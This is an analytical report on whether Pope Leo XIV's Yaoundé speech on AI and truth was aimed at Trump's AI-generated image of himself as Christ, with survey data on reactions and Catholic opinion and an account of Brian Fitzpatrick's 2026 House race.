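The main evidence that the speech was aimed at Trump is its timing. Leo spoke about AI, truth and conflict five days after Trump posted an AI-generated image that caused a conflict. Trump had also insulted Leo on the evening he posted it, which gave Leo a motive. The speech could have been changed late, since AFP quoted a sentence about simulation that is missing from the official English text, which suggests that more than one version existed. A text prepared early can still be revised, as may have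 happened with the Bamenda speech. Leo referred there to points that a nun and an imam had made, so either the organisers had sent him their contributions beforehand or he or an aide had adapted the text.

The evidence that the speech was not aimed at Trump is stronger. Leo had made the same argument in January, in his message for World Communications Day (Vanguard, *Pope warns against risks of AI algorithms*, 2026). He was also finishing an encyclical on AI, which he signed four weeks after the Yaoundé speech. He would probably have discussed AI at a university even if Trump had never posted the image.

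Gerard O'Connell, the Vatican correspondent for America magazine, was on the plane and wrote that all the words reporters were reading as anti-Trump had been "written many days before" Trump's attack. He gave no source and was discussing remarks on war and peace, so his statement doesn't firmly date the AI passage. It fits Leo's account of the Bamenda speech, though. If Leo prepared the Yaoundé speech at about the same time, that was roughly a week before Trump posted the image.

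Leo gave his clearest responses to Trump in conversation with journalists. He answered both the threat to Iran and the personal attack this way, and each time it was obvious which of Trump's words he meant. The AI passage contains no comparable clue. In it, Leo mainly objects that digital interaction replaces human company, which has little to do with an image of Trump in robes.

No known draft or account from an aide shows that anyone added the passage after 12 April, so it is unlikely that Leo wrote it in response to the image. The best evidence for or against this conclusion would be a dated earlier draft, depending on whether it contained the passage.

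### Whether Leo knew how people would hear it

Even if the text was old, Leo could have noticed that it had acquired a new meaning. He evidently followed the coverage, because on Saturday he described how journalists had interpreted the Bamenda speech. Winfield (2026), in *Pope Leo says he carries a photo of a slain Muslim boy*, described him as "keenly aware" of how they had reported and interpreted the trip. On 13 April he had joked about the name Truth Social, so he was alert to the link between Trump's posts and truth. He or his staff could have removed the AI passage or added a sentence to rule out the comparison.

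But this evidence is mostly about war, peace and Leo's dealings with African governments. Winfield made her remark six days after the Yaoundé speech and singled out his sometimes tame public addresses to leaders accused of corruption or authoritarianism. Leo's statement on Saturday does not show what he had read by Friday afternoon, and he did not say on the flights of 18, 21 or 23 April whether he had seen the April image. If he had heard only about Trump's written attack, he would have had less reason to expect the comparison.

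AFP's headline also makes the comparison look more obvious than it was. Reporters at the Associated Press and OSV News knew about the feud and covered the same speech, but they did not make the comparison in their stories.

Even so, the image had been international news all week, and Leo's staff included press officers. Someone in his party probably foresaw a headline of this kind, and quite possibly Leo did too. If so, it would mean only that he accepted the risk. Cutting every sentence that might sound like a criticism of Trump would have let Trump decide what the speech was about, and Leo had good reason to avoid that if, as he said, he had come to Africa mainly as a pastor.

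### Whether the warning applies to the image anyway

The April image fits parts of the Yaoundé speech quite well, even if Leo did not have it in mind. Trump published it on a platform his own company owns, for an audience that had chosen to follow him, which resembles the closed circuits Leo described. The image flattered him and needed no connection with anything he had done. Leo's worry about people's "relationship with truth" also seems apt, because Trump answered critics by saying that the robed figure with a glowing hand was a doctor, which asked the public to disregard what they could see.

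The speech fits the image poorly in other respects. Hardly anyone could have mistaken the image for a photograph, so it did not replace reality the way a convincing fake might. It also did not take the place of a friend or a conversation, which is the harm Leo described most fully. The Christians who called it blasphemous were offended that Trump appeared as Christ, and they would presumably have objected just as much to a painting of the same scene.

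The backlash also did not fit Leo's prediction about bubbles, because many of the first and harshest critics were conservatives, and the post came down in about 13 hours. Supporters impermeable to outside views would have defended the picture or ignored the complaints. Trump's caption two days later, which blamed "Radical Left Lunatics" for disliking such pictures, is a better example of what Leo feared, because it gave Trump's followers an account that left out the objections from their own side.

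Leo's warning applies more to the stream of posts around the image than to the image itself. A single absurd picture is unlikely to change how anyone judges what is true, but dozens a month, mixed with threats of war and policy announcements on the same account, might make it harder to tell which posts to take seriously.

Leo's line in Bamenda about people who manipulate "the very name of God" for political gain describes the April image more directly than anything he said about AI. But he said he had prepared the Bamenda speech before the image appeared on Trump's account.

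## What surveys found about the image and Catholic opinion

Pollsters began asking Americans about the April image two days after Trump deleted it. Three national surveys that month found that most people disliked it, with majorities ranging from about two thirds to almost nine in ten.

### The surveys

The earliest results are in the Angus Reid Institute's *Roiling the religious right* (2026). The institute, a Canadian non-profit, surveyed 1,490 US adults online from 15 to 20 April and asked whether the post "was just a joke" or "went too far". Overall, 68% thought it went too far, about a fifth thought Trump was joking, and 12% were unsure. Among Christians, 64% thought it went too far.

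Angus Reid also asked what Trump was supposed to be in the picture. Twelve percent said a doctor, as Trump had claimed, while 68% said something else and 20% were unsure. Even among supporters of his MAGA movement, only 32% said a doctor.

The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,707 adult citizens from 17 to 20 April, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. YouGov showed them the picture and asked, "What is your reaction to seeing this image?" Of the respondents, 48% chose "I hate it", 23% chose "I dislike it, but I don't think it's important", 11% chose "I like it" and 18% chose "Other".

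The Washington Post, ABC News and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,560 adults from 24 to 28 April. They asked only half of the sample, 1,268 people, about the image, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026). The question was about people's reaction to Trump posting an image that appeared to depict him as Jesus, according to *Americans have favorable view of Pope Leo* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026). Of those asked, 87% reacted negatively, including 69% who were strongly negative.

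This table shows the share of each group that chose a negative answer. The YouGov figures combine people who hated the image with those who disliked it but thought it unimportant.

| Group | Angus Reid: "went too far" | Economist/YouGov: dislike or hate | Post-ABC-Ipsos: negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 68% | 71% | 87% |
| Democrats | 88% | 88% | – |
| Republicans | – | 49% | 79% |
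| MAGA Republicans | 28% | 38% | 73% |
| Other Republicans | 54% | 72% | 94% |
| Catholics | 60% | – | 90% |
| Evangelicals | 60% | – | 87% (white only) |

A fourth poll, by the Democracy Institute, is much weaker evidence. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Key To 2024 Coalition, Catholics Are Increasingly Skeptical Of Trump* (2026) reports that 57% of Catholics called the post "wrong" and 70% did not believe the doctor explanation, while 36% thought Trump was right to criticise Leo. The article gives no sample size, interview dates or full question wording. It describes the poll as one of "religious Republicans", and the institute's director, Patrick Basham, spoke of a majority of "Catholic Republicans". If the institute polled only Republicans, 57% is high for Trump's own party and is not comparable with results for all Catholics.

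### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference comes from the answer choices. Angus Reid made people choose between calling the post a joke and saying it went too far, but many could believe both, as the podcaster Michael Knowles did. Someone with his view could have chosen either answer, so the 68% probably understates how many people disliked the post.

YouGov's answer options had a different gap, with none for people who disliked the picture and thought it mattered but did not hate it. Some of them may have chosen "Other".

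The polls also differed in how they handled people without a clear opinion. Angus Reid offered "Not sure/Can't say" and YouGov offered "Other". Few people in either poll liked the image, and the rest answered negatively or chose one of these options. The Post-ABC-Ipsos question seems to have given people less room to stay neutral. On a similar question in that poll, about Trump's threat to Iranian civilisation, 76% were negative and 21% positive, so about 3% did not take a side.

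Without the 18% who answered "Other," the negative share in YouGov's poll rises from 71% to 87%, the same as the Post-ABC-Ipsos total. The same calculation raises Angus Reid's figure only to about 77%, probably because its respondents had to choose between calling the image a joke and saying it went too far.

But this does not explain the results for Republicans. Even excluding "Other" answers, about 64% of Republicans in YouGov's survey disliked the picture, compared with 79% in the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll. The way the poll described the picture may explain the gap. People who saw the picture could decide whether it showed Jesus, a doctor or a patriotic fantasy. The Post-ABC-Ipsos question, as Guskin and Schreier describe it, mentioned Jesus and asked about Trump's decision to post the image. A Republican who saw only flags and eagles in the picture might still object to a president posting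 himself as Jesus.

Nobody showed the picture to half of a sample and described it to the other half, so the size of the effect of seeing it is unknown. Angus Reid did not say in its release whether respondents saw the picture.

The samples differed too. Ipsos uses a panel of households that it recruits by mail through random sampling. Angus Reid drew its sample from members of its own online forum and gave a margin of error "for comparison purposes only", because the usual formula assumes a random sample of the population.

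### Disliking the image and supporting Trump

White evangelicals are the clearest example of people disliking the image without turning against Trump. In the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll, 87% of them reacted negatively to it, 61% strongly. Yet about seven in ten approved of his performance as president, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll finds broad rejection of religion-related messages from Trump, Hegseth*. Together, these figures mean that more than half of white evangelicals both disliked the image and approved of Trump.

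Among Republicans in general, too, 79% disliked the image while 85% approved of Trump. They viewed his quarrel with Leo differently from the image. National Catholic Reporter notes that 76% reacted positively to his false claim about Leo and an Iranian nuclear weapon.

Some Trump voters told The Washington Post how they reacted to the image, in the story that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. Kimberly Chopin, a Catholic from Louisiana, found it offensive and said, "There is only one Jesus!" Kristine Rooff, an evangelical from Missouri, did not believe Trump had posted it, although he had said he did. She still admired him as a strong man. Cindy Luna, a Hispanic Catholic from Nevada, said the image and other posts had made her more sceptical of politics in general.

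Among conservatives, churchgoers disliked the picture most. YouGov found that 67% of conservatives who attended services at least weekly disliked or hated it, compared with 48% of those who seldom or never went. This fits the complaint that the picture was blasphemous, which should matter more to believers. In the whole sample, frequent churchgoers were less likely than other respondents to hate the picture, but they were also more likely to be conservatives and Trump supporters.

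Most voters considered other problems more pressing. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters between 17 and 20 April to name the country's most important issue in their own words. Prices or the cost of living were named by 26%, the economy or jobs by 17%, and Iran or war by 11%. The published categories do not include religion or the pope.

### What Catholics thought of Leo and the dispute over Iran

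Most American Catholics liked Leo, but the estimates again depended on how pollsters treated people without a clear opinion. In the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll, 61% of Catholics viewed him favourably, 14% unfavourably, and 25% had no opinion. YouGov found 63% favourable and 20% unfavourable. A Pew Research Center survey conducted between 26 May and 1 June found 78% favourable and 12% unfavourable (Smith, 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*). Pew separately counted people who had never heard of Leo, but its results have no category for people who knew of him and had no opinion, so some people with only a vague good impression probably chose "mostly favourable".

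Guskin and Schreier compared Leo with earlier popes by subtracting unfavourable ratings from favourable ones. His score among Catholics was 47 points, below Francis's 88 in 2013 and Benedict XVI's 61 in 2008. But the earlier surveys probably made it harder to give no opinion. People interviewed by telephone in earlier polls had to volunteer that they had no opinion, while people online could select that answer (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). Leo's lower score comes largely from the quarter of Catholics who had no opinion, so it does not mean that many disliked him.

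When YouGov asked whom they agreed with more about the Iran war, 42% of Catholics chose Leo and 31% chose Trump and Vance. Among Protestants, 44% chose Trump and Vance and 39% chose Leo. In the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll, 70% of Catholics reacted positively to Leo's 7 April appeal to Americans to contact Congress and work for peace.

Many Catholics had doubts about the war before Trump attacked Leo. A Fox News survey in March found that 55% of Catholic voters opposed military force against Iran and 60% disapproved of Trump's handling of the conflict, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Trails Pope By Wide Margin In US Poll* (2026). In a CBS News poll published on 13 April, 56% of Catholics opposed the military action. Zeale (2026) reported that those who went to church weekly were evenly split. Some of the Catholics who agreed with Leo about the war in late April may therefore have held that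 view before he expressed it.

Fewer Catholics objected to Trump's attack on Leo than to the April image. In Angus Reid's survey, 54% of Catholics called his criticism of the pope unacceptable, compared with 58% of all adults. In the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll, 61% of Catholics reacted negatively to his false claim about Leo and nuclear weapons, while 90% reacted negatively to the image. Among Hispanic Catholics, 71% reacted negatively to the claim.

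By June, the quarrel had divided Catholics largely by party. Pew asked 1,848 Catholics whether Trump had been too critical of Leo and whether Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration. Overall, 51% thought Trump had been too critical, and 19% thought Leo had. Among Catholics who were Republicans or leaned Republican, 39% thought Leo had been too critical, and 32% thought Trump had. The survey asked about Leo himself, so these results do not measure opinion of the Vatican as a whole.

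Smith also combined the two answers. Among Catholic Republicans, 28% blamed only Leo for being too critical, 21% blamed only Trump and 11% blamed both. The largest group, 40%, blamed neither or gave no opinion, so about half of Catholic Republicans did not blame one man alone.

### Trump's approval before the image

Catholic approval of Trump had fallen before the April image existed. Pew's *White evangelicals remain among Trump's strongest supporters* (Rotolo and Smith, 2026) gives separate figures for white and Hispanic Catholics because their views differ so much. The table shows the share who approved of how Trump was doing his job.

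| Pew survey | All US adults | White Catholics | Hispanic Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 47% | 59% | 31% |
| April 2025 | 40% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 41% | 54% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 38% | 48% | 25% |
| September 2025 | 40% | 56% | 23% |
| January 2026 | 37% | 52% | 23% |

Approval among white Catholics fell seven points between February 2025 and January 2026, a statistically significant drop. It was already 51% in April 2025, before Trump posted the papal image and the cardinals elected Leo. The rating then rose and fell, including an eight-point jump between August and September 2025, though some of that movement was probably chance.

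Hispanic Catholics' approval fell eight points, but this smaller group's decline was significant only by a looser standard. Rotolo (2026), in *Americans have become more likely to say Trump is not too or...*, found that 80% of Hispanic Catholics considered Trump not very religious or not religious at all in a survey of 6 to 12 April, up from 60% in autumn 2024. Almost all of those interviews must have taken place before Trump posted the image late on 12 April.

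PRRI, a research institute that studies religion and politics, found less change than Pew. Its *New Poll* (2026) put the share of white Catholics with a favourable view of Trump at a steady 53% up to February 2026. PRRI asked whether people liked Trump, while Pew asked about his performance. A voter can like a president and still think he is doing a bad job, so the findings do not necessarily conflict.

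### Why estimates of Catholic approval vary

The April surveys differed by up to 13 points on Catholic approval of Trump. Angus Reid found 47% approval between 15 and 20 April, Fox News found 51% among Catholic registered voters between 17 and 20 April, and the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll found 38% between 24 and 28 April.

One reason is that Catholics are only about a fifth of American adults. A national survey of 1,000 people includes roughly 200 of them, which gives a margin of error of about seven points even with a perfectly random sample. Results for white or Hispanic Catholics alone have larger margins. Fox News publishes results only for groups of at least 100 people, but a group of 100 has a margin of about ten points.

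The Angus Reid survey included 307 Catholics, and the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll included 559, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. Only about half of those 559 would have answered the question about the image, so the margin on the 90% negative result is wider. The nine-point gap between the two surveys on Trump's approval is slightly larger than chance alone would normally produce.

The mix of Catholics in each sample probably matters too. Hispanics make up 36% of Catholic adults, according to Pew figures in Catholic Review (2026). In January, Pew found that 52% of white Catholics and 23% of Hispanic Catholics approved of Trump. At those rates, a sample made up only of these two groups would put his approval at about 42% if it were 36% Hispanic and about 46% if it were 20% Hispanic, even if no one had changed their mind.

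This may explain part of the gap between Angus Reid and Post-ABC-Ipsos. Among white Catholics alone, they found 55% and 49%, respectively, a difference of six points instead of nine. Axios' *Poll* (2026) notes that Ipsos also interviewed people in both English and Spanish. That would make it easier to include Hispanic Catholics who prefer Spanish.

Fox News surveyed registered voters, so it left out non-citizens and citizens who had not registered. A survey with too many regular churchgoers would overstate Trump's approval among Catholics. In the CBS News poll, his approval was 58% among Catholics who attended church at least weekly and 42% among the rest.

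The difference between 47% and 38% therefore does not show that Trump lost nine points among Catholics in a week. Comparing polls from one pollster that uses the same method each time is safer, though small samples are still a problem.

### What comparisons before and after the image can show

The Fox News polls are the closest to a before-and-after comparison. Trump's approval among Catholic voters was 52% from 28 February to 2 March, 48% on 20–23 March and 51% on 17–20 April. Arnold (2026), in *Catholic support for President Donald Trump drops below 50% amid Iran war*, reported the 48% figure as a dip during the war. That survey ended almost three weeks before Trump posted the image.

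Newsweek's *Trump's approval rating rises with Catholics after bashing Pope Leo* (2026) treated the April recovery as evidence that the feud had not hurt Trump. The poll series is evidence against a sudden collapse in Catholic support. But with around 200 Catholics in each survey, a three-point rise could easily be chance, and the surveys could just as easily have missed a real three-point fall. To measure a change that small with reasonable confidence, a pollster would need to survey more than 2,000 Catholics both before and after the image, far more than any of the April polls included.

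Catholic approval in the Post-ABC-Ipsos poll was ten points lower than in February 2025, which seems to show the opposite. But approval among all adults also fell eight points over those 14 months, from 45% to 37%, so Catholics moved only slightly more than adults overall. Approval fell further among white Catholics, from 63% to 49%, but Pew's figures suggest that much of that drop happened in the first months of Trump's term.

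National polls taken around the time of the image disagreed on whether Trump lost support. His approval rose from 41% to 42% in Fox News polls between March and April. It stayed at 36% in a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,557 adults, according to The Daily Beast. In AP-NORC's *Fewer approve of Trump's handling of the economy* (2026), it fell from 38% to 33%, but approval of his economic record fell more, from 38% to 30%.

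Even a clear fall in Trump's approval would be hard to attribute to the image. Trump attacked Leo less than an hour before posting it, and the US blockade of Iran began the next morning. Americans were also worried about prices. Shepard, Kiley and colleagues (2026) found in *Trump Loses Ground on Several Personal Traits as Approval Rating Slips* that his approval among his own 2024 voters fell from 83% in January to 78% in late April. That decline could reflect any of these factors, or events earlier in the year.

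Surveying the same Catholics before and after 12 April would show who had changed their minds. Comparing them with similar non-Catholics would help separate a specifically Catholic reaction from general discontent. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the image from that of the attack on Leo, since most people would have heard about both at once. An experiment could help with this, for example by reminding some people of the image and others of the attack before asking about Trump, but it would measure the effect of a reminder and not of the original event.

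The quarrel may have changed Catholic Republicans' opinion of Leo more than Catholics' opinion of Trump. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the share of Catholic Republicans with an unfavourable view of Leo rose from 6% to 22%, according to Smith. This period, too, includes months in which Leo criticised Trump's policies on migrants and war, so the rise cannot be attributed entirely to the April dispute.

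David Buckley, a political scientist at the University of Louisville, told National Catholic Reporter that discontent over religion might matter in future elections. But he warned against assuming that religious Americans would "automatically abandon the president", because partisanship was still so powerful.

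## Brian Fitzpatrick and the Catholic vote in November 2026

Republicans had reason to worry about Catholic voters in April 2026. Catholics cast about one vote in five. In 2024, Trump won 55% of the Catholic vote and his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris, won 43%, according to a Pew Research Center study reported by Catholic News Agency. Pew surveyed 8,942 citizens and checked commercial voter files to see which of them had voted.

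That lead was not secure. In the 2018 midterms, during Trump's first term, Catholics favoured Democratic House candidates by 50% to 49%, according to exit poll data in Pew Research Center's *How religious groups voted in the midterm elections* (2018). In 2010 and 2014, when Barack Obama was president, they favoured Republicans by about ten points. In all three years, they supported the president's party less than they had when he was elected. Republicans could therefore expect to lose some Catholic votes in 2026 even if Trump had never mentioned the pope.

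### What forecasters expected

Ryan Burge, who studies religion and politics at Washington University in St. Louis, made the boldest predictions. *Trump's attacks on Pope Leo are hurting recent GOP gains* (Pereira, 2026) quoted him as saying that most Catholics adored Leo and were appalled by the attack, "especially with that meme". He thought April might be "the inflection point where many Catholics turn away from the Republican Party", and called the quarrel "definitely the biggest factor" that would hurt the party among Catholics in the midterms.

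In the same interview, Burge also said that deportations, military action and a weak economy were already driving some Catholics away from Trump before the quarrel, and that it was hard to predict whether more of them would vote for Democrats.

Burge thought Trump would attack Republican candidates who criticised him in public and withhold his support in the midterms, but that candidates who backed him would lose Catholics who were "on the fence and disturbed by these comments". He told Scanlon that Catholics made up roughly 21% of the Republican electorate and were concentrated in competitive states such as Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan. He also considered them more likely than evangelicals to desert the party, because by his estimate they were 12 to 15 points less conservative.

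The electoral map only partly supported this argument. The three Senate races then rated as toss-ups were in Ohio, Maine and Michigan, where Scanlon noted that only about 15% of people are Catholic. Four states with larger Catholic shares had competitive House races: Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, with more than 20%, and New York and New Jersey, with more than 30%. Republicans were therefore more likely to lose House seats than Senate seats because of a Catholic reaction.

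Other forecasters thought the quarrel would matter less. Daniel Alvarez, who teaches religion at Florida International University, estimated that about 40% of the Republican base was intensely loyal to Trump, but thought the April image, the attack on Leo, living costs and the Iran war might give others "second thoughts". Andrew Chesnut, a historian of Catholicism at Virginia Commonwealth University, expected white Catholics to keep voting Republican, but by smaller margins, and Democrats to win back many Hispanic Catholics. He saw a possible sign of this in the 2025 elections for governor in New Jersey and Virginia, which were held months before the image appeared.

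Kelsey Reinhardt, the president of CatholicVote, called Trump's attack on Leo "surprising, shocking, disappointing" but said it was too early to tell whether Catholics would stay in his coalition. She said that was often "a question of policies".

### Fitzpatrick's statement of 13 April

Few Republicans had more at stake than Brian Fitzpatrick, a lifelong Catholic who had represented Pennsylvania's 1st Congressional District for almost ten years. The district covers all of Bucks County, in suburban Philadelphia, and part of neighbouring Montgomery County. CBS News' *Let the pope have his say* reported that Bucks County had 33 Catholic parishes and that more than a third of its residents were Catholic.

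In 2024, Trump became the first Republican presidential candidate in 36 years to carry the county, winning it by a few hundred votes, but Harris narrowly won the district as a whole. Fitzpatrick won the district by about 13 points in the same election. Many people must therefore have voted for both Harris and Fitzpatrick, and he needed to keep their support.

On Monday 13 April, the day after Trump attacked Leo, Fitzpatrick condemned the president's remarks "in the strongest possible terms". He called them "disgraceful, beneath the dignity of the presidency", and asked Trump to withdraw them and apologise. He said Leo was not a partisan figure and had a "solemn responsibility" to speak about war and peace. Trump had claimed to have caused Leo's election, and Fitzpatrick called it absurd to suggest that a pope "somehow owes his place to a politician".

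The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Republican Brian Fitzpatrick condemns Trump’s attack on Pope Leo XIV* noted that Fitzpatrick often avoided harsh criticism of Trump. He used much stronger language to defend the pope than he had a week earlier, when he called comments threatening Iranian civilisation "blatantly irresponsible" without naming Trump, who had made them.

Fitzpatrick's statement never mentions the April image, though two phrases might seem to refer to it. He wrote that many Catholics would find Trump's words "plainly sacrilegious", and other critics were calling the picture sacrilegious too. He also wrote that "demeaning the Holy Father while elevating oneself" was arrogance, which would aptly describe a president who insults the pope and then poses as Christ.

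But the grammar suggests that Fitzpatrick meant the written attack. He called "these comments" "sacrilegious", and his previous sentence was about Trump's claim to have put Leo in the Vatican. Taking credit for a pope's election is also a way of elevating oneself. Fitzpatrick may also have had the picture in mind, which had been in the news since the previous evening, but he did not ask Trump to apologise for it. He may have seen no need to if Trump had already deleted it by then.

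### Other Republican officeholders

Senator Dave McCormick, also a Pennsylvania Republican, was much milder. Asked about the attack at a conference on Tuesday 14 April, he said, "I didn't love it." He wished Trump hadn't done it because it was "distracting from this moment we're in". He was complaining about political timing and did not say whether Trump had wronged the pope. McCormick had won a six-year term in 2024, so he was not up for re-election in November.

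House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, telling reporters on Wednesday that religious leaders could say what they liked, but "if you wade into political waters, I think you should expect some political response". Johnson had also told Trump how badly people were taking the image, and said Trump deleted it after that. He evidently thought the image needed fixing but considered Trump's attack on Leo legitimate. Vice President Vance and Tom Homan, who runs Trump's border policy, also sided with Trump against Leo, according to Pereira.

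These reactions fit Burge's dilemma fairly well. Fitzpatrick needed voters who disliked Trump, and he spoke most strongly. Vance and Homan worked for Trump, and Johnson needed his help to pass laws. Conviction could also explain some of this, since Fitzpatrick was defending the head of his own church.

His statement left open what he would do about the war Leo and Trump had clashed over. In March he had voted against a resolution to stop US military action against Iran unless Congress approved it, calling the resolution "recklessly over-broad". Only two Republicans voted for it. In April he introduced his own resolution to enforce the War Powers Act, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can wage war without Congress's approval, but it had not reached a vote when CBS News reported on the race later that month.

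Bob Harvie, a Bucks County commissioner and then the favourite for the Democratic nomination, attacked Fitzpatrick's voting record. He said Fitzpatrick could talk about how upset he was with Trump, but that he had not seen him "cast a vote that matters when it comes to stopping Trump's agenda". Fitzpatrick replied that he had condemned the statement and introduced the resolution, and asked what Harvie was talking about. He could also point to his 2025 vote against Trump's main tax and spending law.

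Harvie is Catholic too, and the two men grew up in parishes six miles apart. Catholic voters who wanted to punish Trump for insulting the pope could choose between a Catholic Democrat and a Catholic Republican who had already denounced the insult. This made the race a poor test of the quarrel's effect on Catholic voters. They could vote against Fitzpatrick to oppose Trump's party, but they had little reason to complain about how Fitzpatrick had treated Leo.

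### What Catholics in Bucks County said

Reporters went to Mass in Bucks County to ask people about Trump's quarrel with Leo. At St Michael the Archangel in Levittown, Cassandra Thornton said she had voted for Trump in 2024, but that he "crossed the line" with his attacks on Leo and she had "lost all respect" for what he was preaching. *In a toss-up congressional district, Catholics reflect on Trump's pope comments* (Russell-Sluchansky, 2026) reported that the remarks might affect her vote for Congress, but she thought it was too early to decide.

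Her fiancé, Thomas Black, had recently left active military service. He called Iran a threat but thought Leo was entitled to speak for peace, and said that attacking the pope was "a very quick way to lose Catholic support". Another parishioner, Mike Bolli, wanted Trump to apologise and was sure he never would.

WHYY's *Some Catholics in Bucks County who voted for Trump express buyer's remorse* (2026) shows less remorse than its headline suggests. Bolli voted for Trump only in 2016 and opposed him in both elections since, so the quarrel did not change his mind. Thornton is the only person in the story who voted for Trump in 2024 and was clearly having second thoughts because of the quarrel.

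Bob Gabriel, who had attended St Michael's since 1969, thought Leo was the one who had gone too far. He respected the pope but found some of his political comments poorly thought out, and he supported the bombing of Iran. Dennis McGee Jr., a local Republican committee member who told CBS News that he went to Mass seven days a week, said that Catholics must accept what a pope teaches infallibly, but that Leo's criticism of the war was only "a general statement".

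Two other parishioners judged Fitzpatrick separately from Trump. Pat Balcer, a Republican who had never supported Trump, liked the congressman for crossing party lines and said, "Let the pope have his say." William Watkins, a Democrat who had voted for Fitzpatrick before, did not think he was a bad candidate but expected to vote against him "as a protest" if the war had not ended by November.

Watkins's answer was the most worrying for Fitzpatrick, because no statement about the pope could satisfy a voter who wanted the war to end. Voters in the district had already replaced Fitzpatrick's older brother Mike, who had supported funding for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, with a Democrat in 2006. Mike won the seat back in 2010.

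None of the parishioners quoted in these stories mentioned the April image. They talked about Trump's words, Leo's right to speak, and the war. A handful of people outside two churches cannot represent a district, and the reporters were asking about the quarrel with the pope. Still, if the image had upset them most, at least one would probably have brought it up.

### The campaign and the result

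Trump attacked Leo again in June and August, and in October a White House photograph of bishops praying with Trump led to another dispute. By election day, the April image was almost seven months old, and anyone still angry on the pope's behalf had several more recent reasons to be.

Harvie campaigned mainly on other subjects. Associated Press' *Democrat Bob Harvie wins election to U.S. House* (2026) reports that he criticised Fitzpatrick for holding no public town halls and for failing to stand up to Trump, especially over tariffs and petrol prices. Harvie also had the support of Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor. The agency's summary mentions neither the pope nor the image.

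Harvie won on 3 November by more than five points, according to WHYY's *Blue wave in Bucks* (2026). No Democrat had won the seat since 2008. He credited his volunteers and his focus on the cost of living, and said people were "tired of what's happening in Washington". Steve Santarsiero, the county's Democratic chair, called economic concerns "probably the most important issue". Winners have an interest in crediting their own message, but this explanation matches what voters nationwide were telling pollsters.

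Fitzpatrick's lead of about 13 points had become a deficit of more than five, a swing of at least 18 points. A comparison with the national result suggests that voters were not rejecting him personally. Harris and Trump had nearly tied in the district in 2024, when Trump won the national popular vote by about a point and a half. Democrats won the national House vote in 2026 by about 13 points, according to Hale (2026), in *NBC Exit Poll*. If the district had shifted from its presidential result as much as the country did, a typical Republican would have lost it by 14 or 15 points.

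Fitzpatrick therefore seems to have done about nine points better than a typical Republican would have, down from about 13 in 2024. This estimate is rough because districts don't shift exactly as the country does, but it suggests that he kept most of his appeal to voters who disliked Trump, and that it was no longer enough. Speaking up for Leo may have helped him keep that appeal, but so may his votes against his party and his ten years of local service.

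WHYY reported that Democrats won the governorship, a majority of Pennsylvania's U.S. House seats, and both chambers of the state legislature. Republicans had held ten of the state's 17 House seats, so at least one besides Fitzpatrick's must have changed hands.

The local trend had also been against Fitzpatrick for years. When he first won his seat in 2016, Republicans held all but one of Bucks County's 12 elected county offices, but by April 2026 Democrats held 11 of them. Harvie thought Trump's supporters would turn out only when Trump was on the ballot. If Harvie was right, some of the swing came from Trump supporters who stayed home and had not necessarily changed their minds.

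### How Catholics voted

In national exit polls, 50% of Catholics voted for Democratic House candidates in 2026 and 49% for Republicans. Estimates of how far Catholics had shifted since 2024 vary widely, mainly because surveys give different figures for the 2024 Catholic vote.

| Election | Survey | Democratic | Republican | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, House | Exit poll | 50% | 49% | Democrats by 1 |
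| 2024, president | Exit poll | 39% | 59% | Trump by 20 |
| 2024, president | Fox News voter survey | 44% | 55% | Trump by 11 |
| 2024, president | Pew, checked against voter files | 43% | 55% | Trump by 12 |
| 2026, House | NBC exit poll and Fox News voter survey | 50% | 49% | Democrats by 1 |

Hale, whose newsletter supports Leo, used the exit polls for both years and reported a swing of 21 points. Mesa (2026), in *White Evangelical Support for Republicans Ticked Up Despite Blue Tsunami*, gave the Fox News figures, which show a swing of 12 points. NBC and Fox agreed on how Catholics voted in 2026, how white evangelicals voted, and how many white evangelical voters there were. The two may share some or all of their data, so their agreement is not strong confirmation.

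Whether Catholics moved more than other Americans also depends on whether one uses the exit polls or Fox's figures. All voters swung towards Democrats by about 14 or 15 points, from Trump's popular-vote lead in 2024 to the Democratic lead in the House vote. In the exit polls, Catholics swung six or seven points more than that. Fox's figures show no such gap, with a swing of 12 points for Catholics and about 13 for all voters. The figure for all voters combines the Fox results that Mesa reports for white evangelicals and for everyone else, weighted by the size of each group.

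Pew's figure for 2024 should be the most reliable of the three, because Pew confirmed that the people in its study had voted. Measured from that figure, Catholics swung by 13 points, slightly less than the country as a whole. This comparison mixes two kinds of survey, and Pew has not yet published a comparable study of 2026. But Pew's and Fox's figures for 2024 are close, so the exit poll probably overstated Trump's Catholic lead that year and therefore the size of the swing.

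Exit polls can be wrong by several points for a group of this size. In 2020 the networks' exit poll showed Joe Biden ahead among Catholics, 51% to 47%, while AP VoteCast, a large voter survey for the Associated Press, showed Trump ahead, 50% to 49%. Hale also repeated America magazine's warning that the 2026 figures were still being adjusted the day after the vote.

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the election. Hale wrote that a correction of a few points would not erase such a large move. Ferullo (2026), in *What's the matter with Catholic voters?*, complained that nearly every major group had shifted dramatically while the Catholic electorate decided "to merely dip its toe in the water". Schlumpf (2026), in *Split Down the Middle Again*, put the Catholic shift at eight to 16 points and described it as a course correction after an unusually Republican year.

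The comparison with 2018 supports Schlumpf. Catholics split 50% to 49% in both midterms, but Democrats won the national House vote by eight to nine points in 2018 and by about 13 in 2026. Compared with the rest of the country, Catholics were more Republican after the quarrel with Leo than in 2018.

Catholics split evenly overall, but groups of Catholics voted very differently. Hale, citing America, reported that 65% of Hispanic Catholics and 87% of Black Catholics voted for Democrats, while 56% of white Catholics voted for Republicans. Among white Catholics without a college degree, 63% voted Republican. Catholic women leaned towards Democrats and Catholic men towards Republicans.

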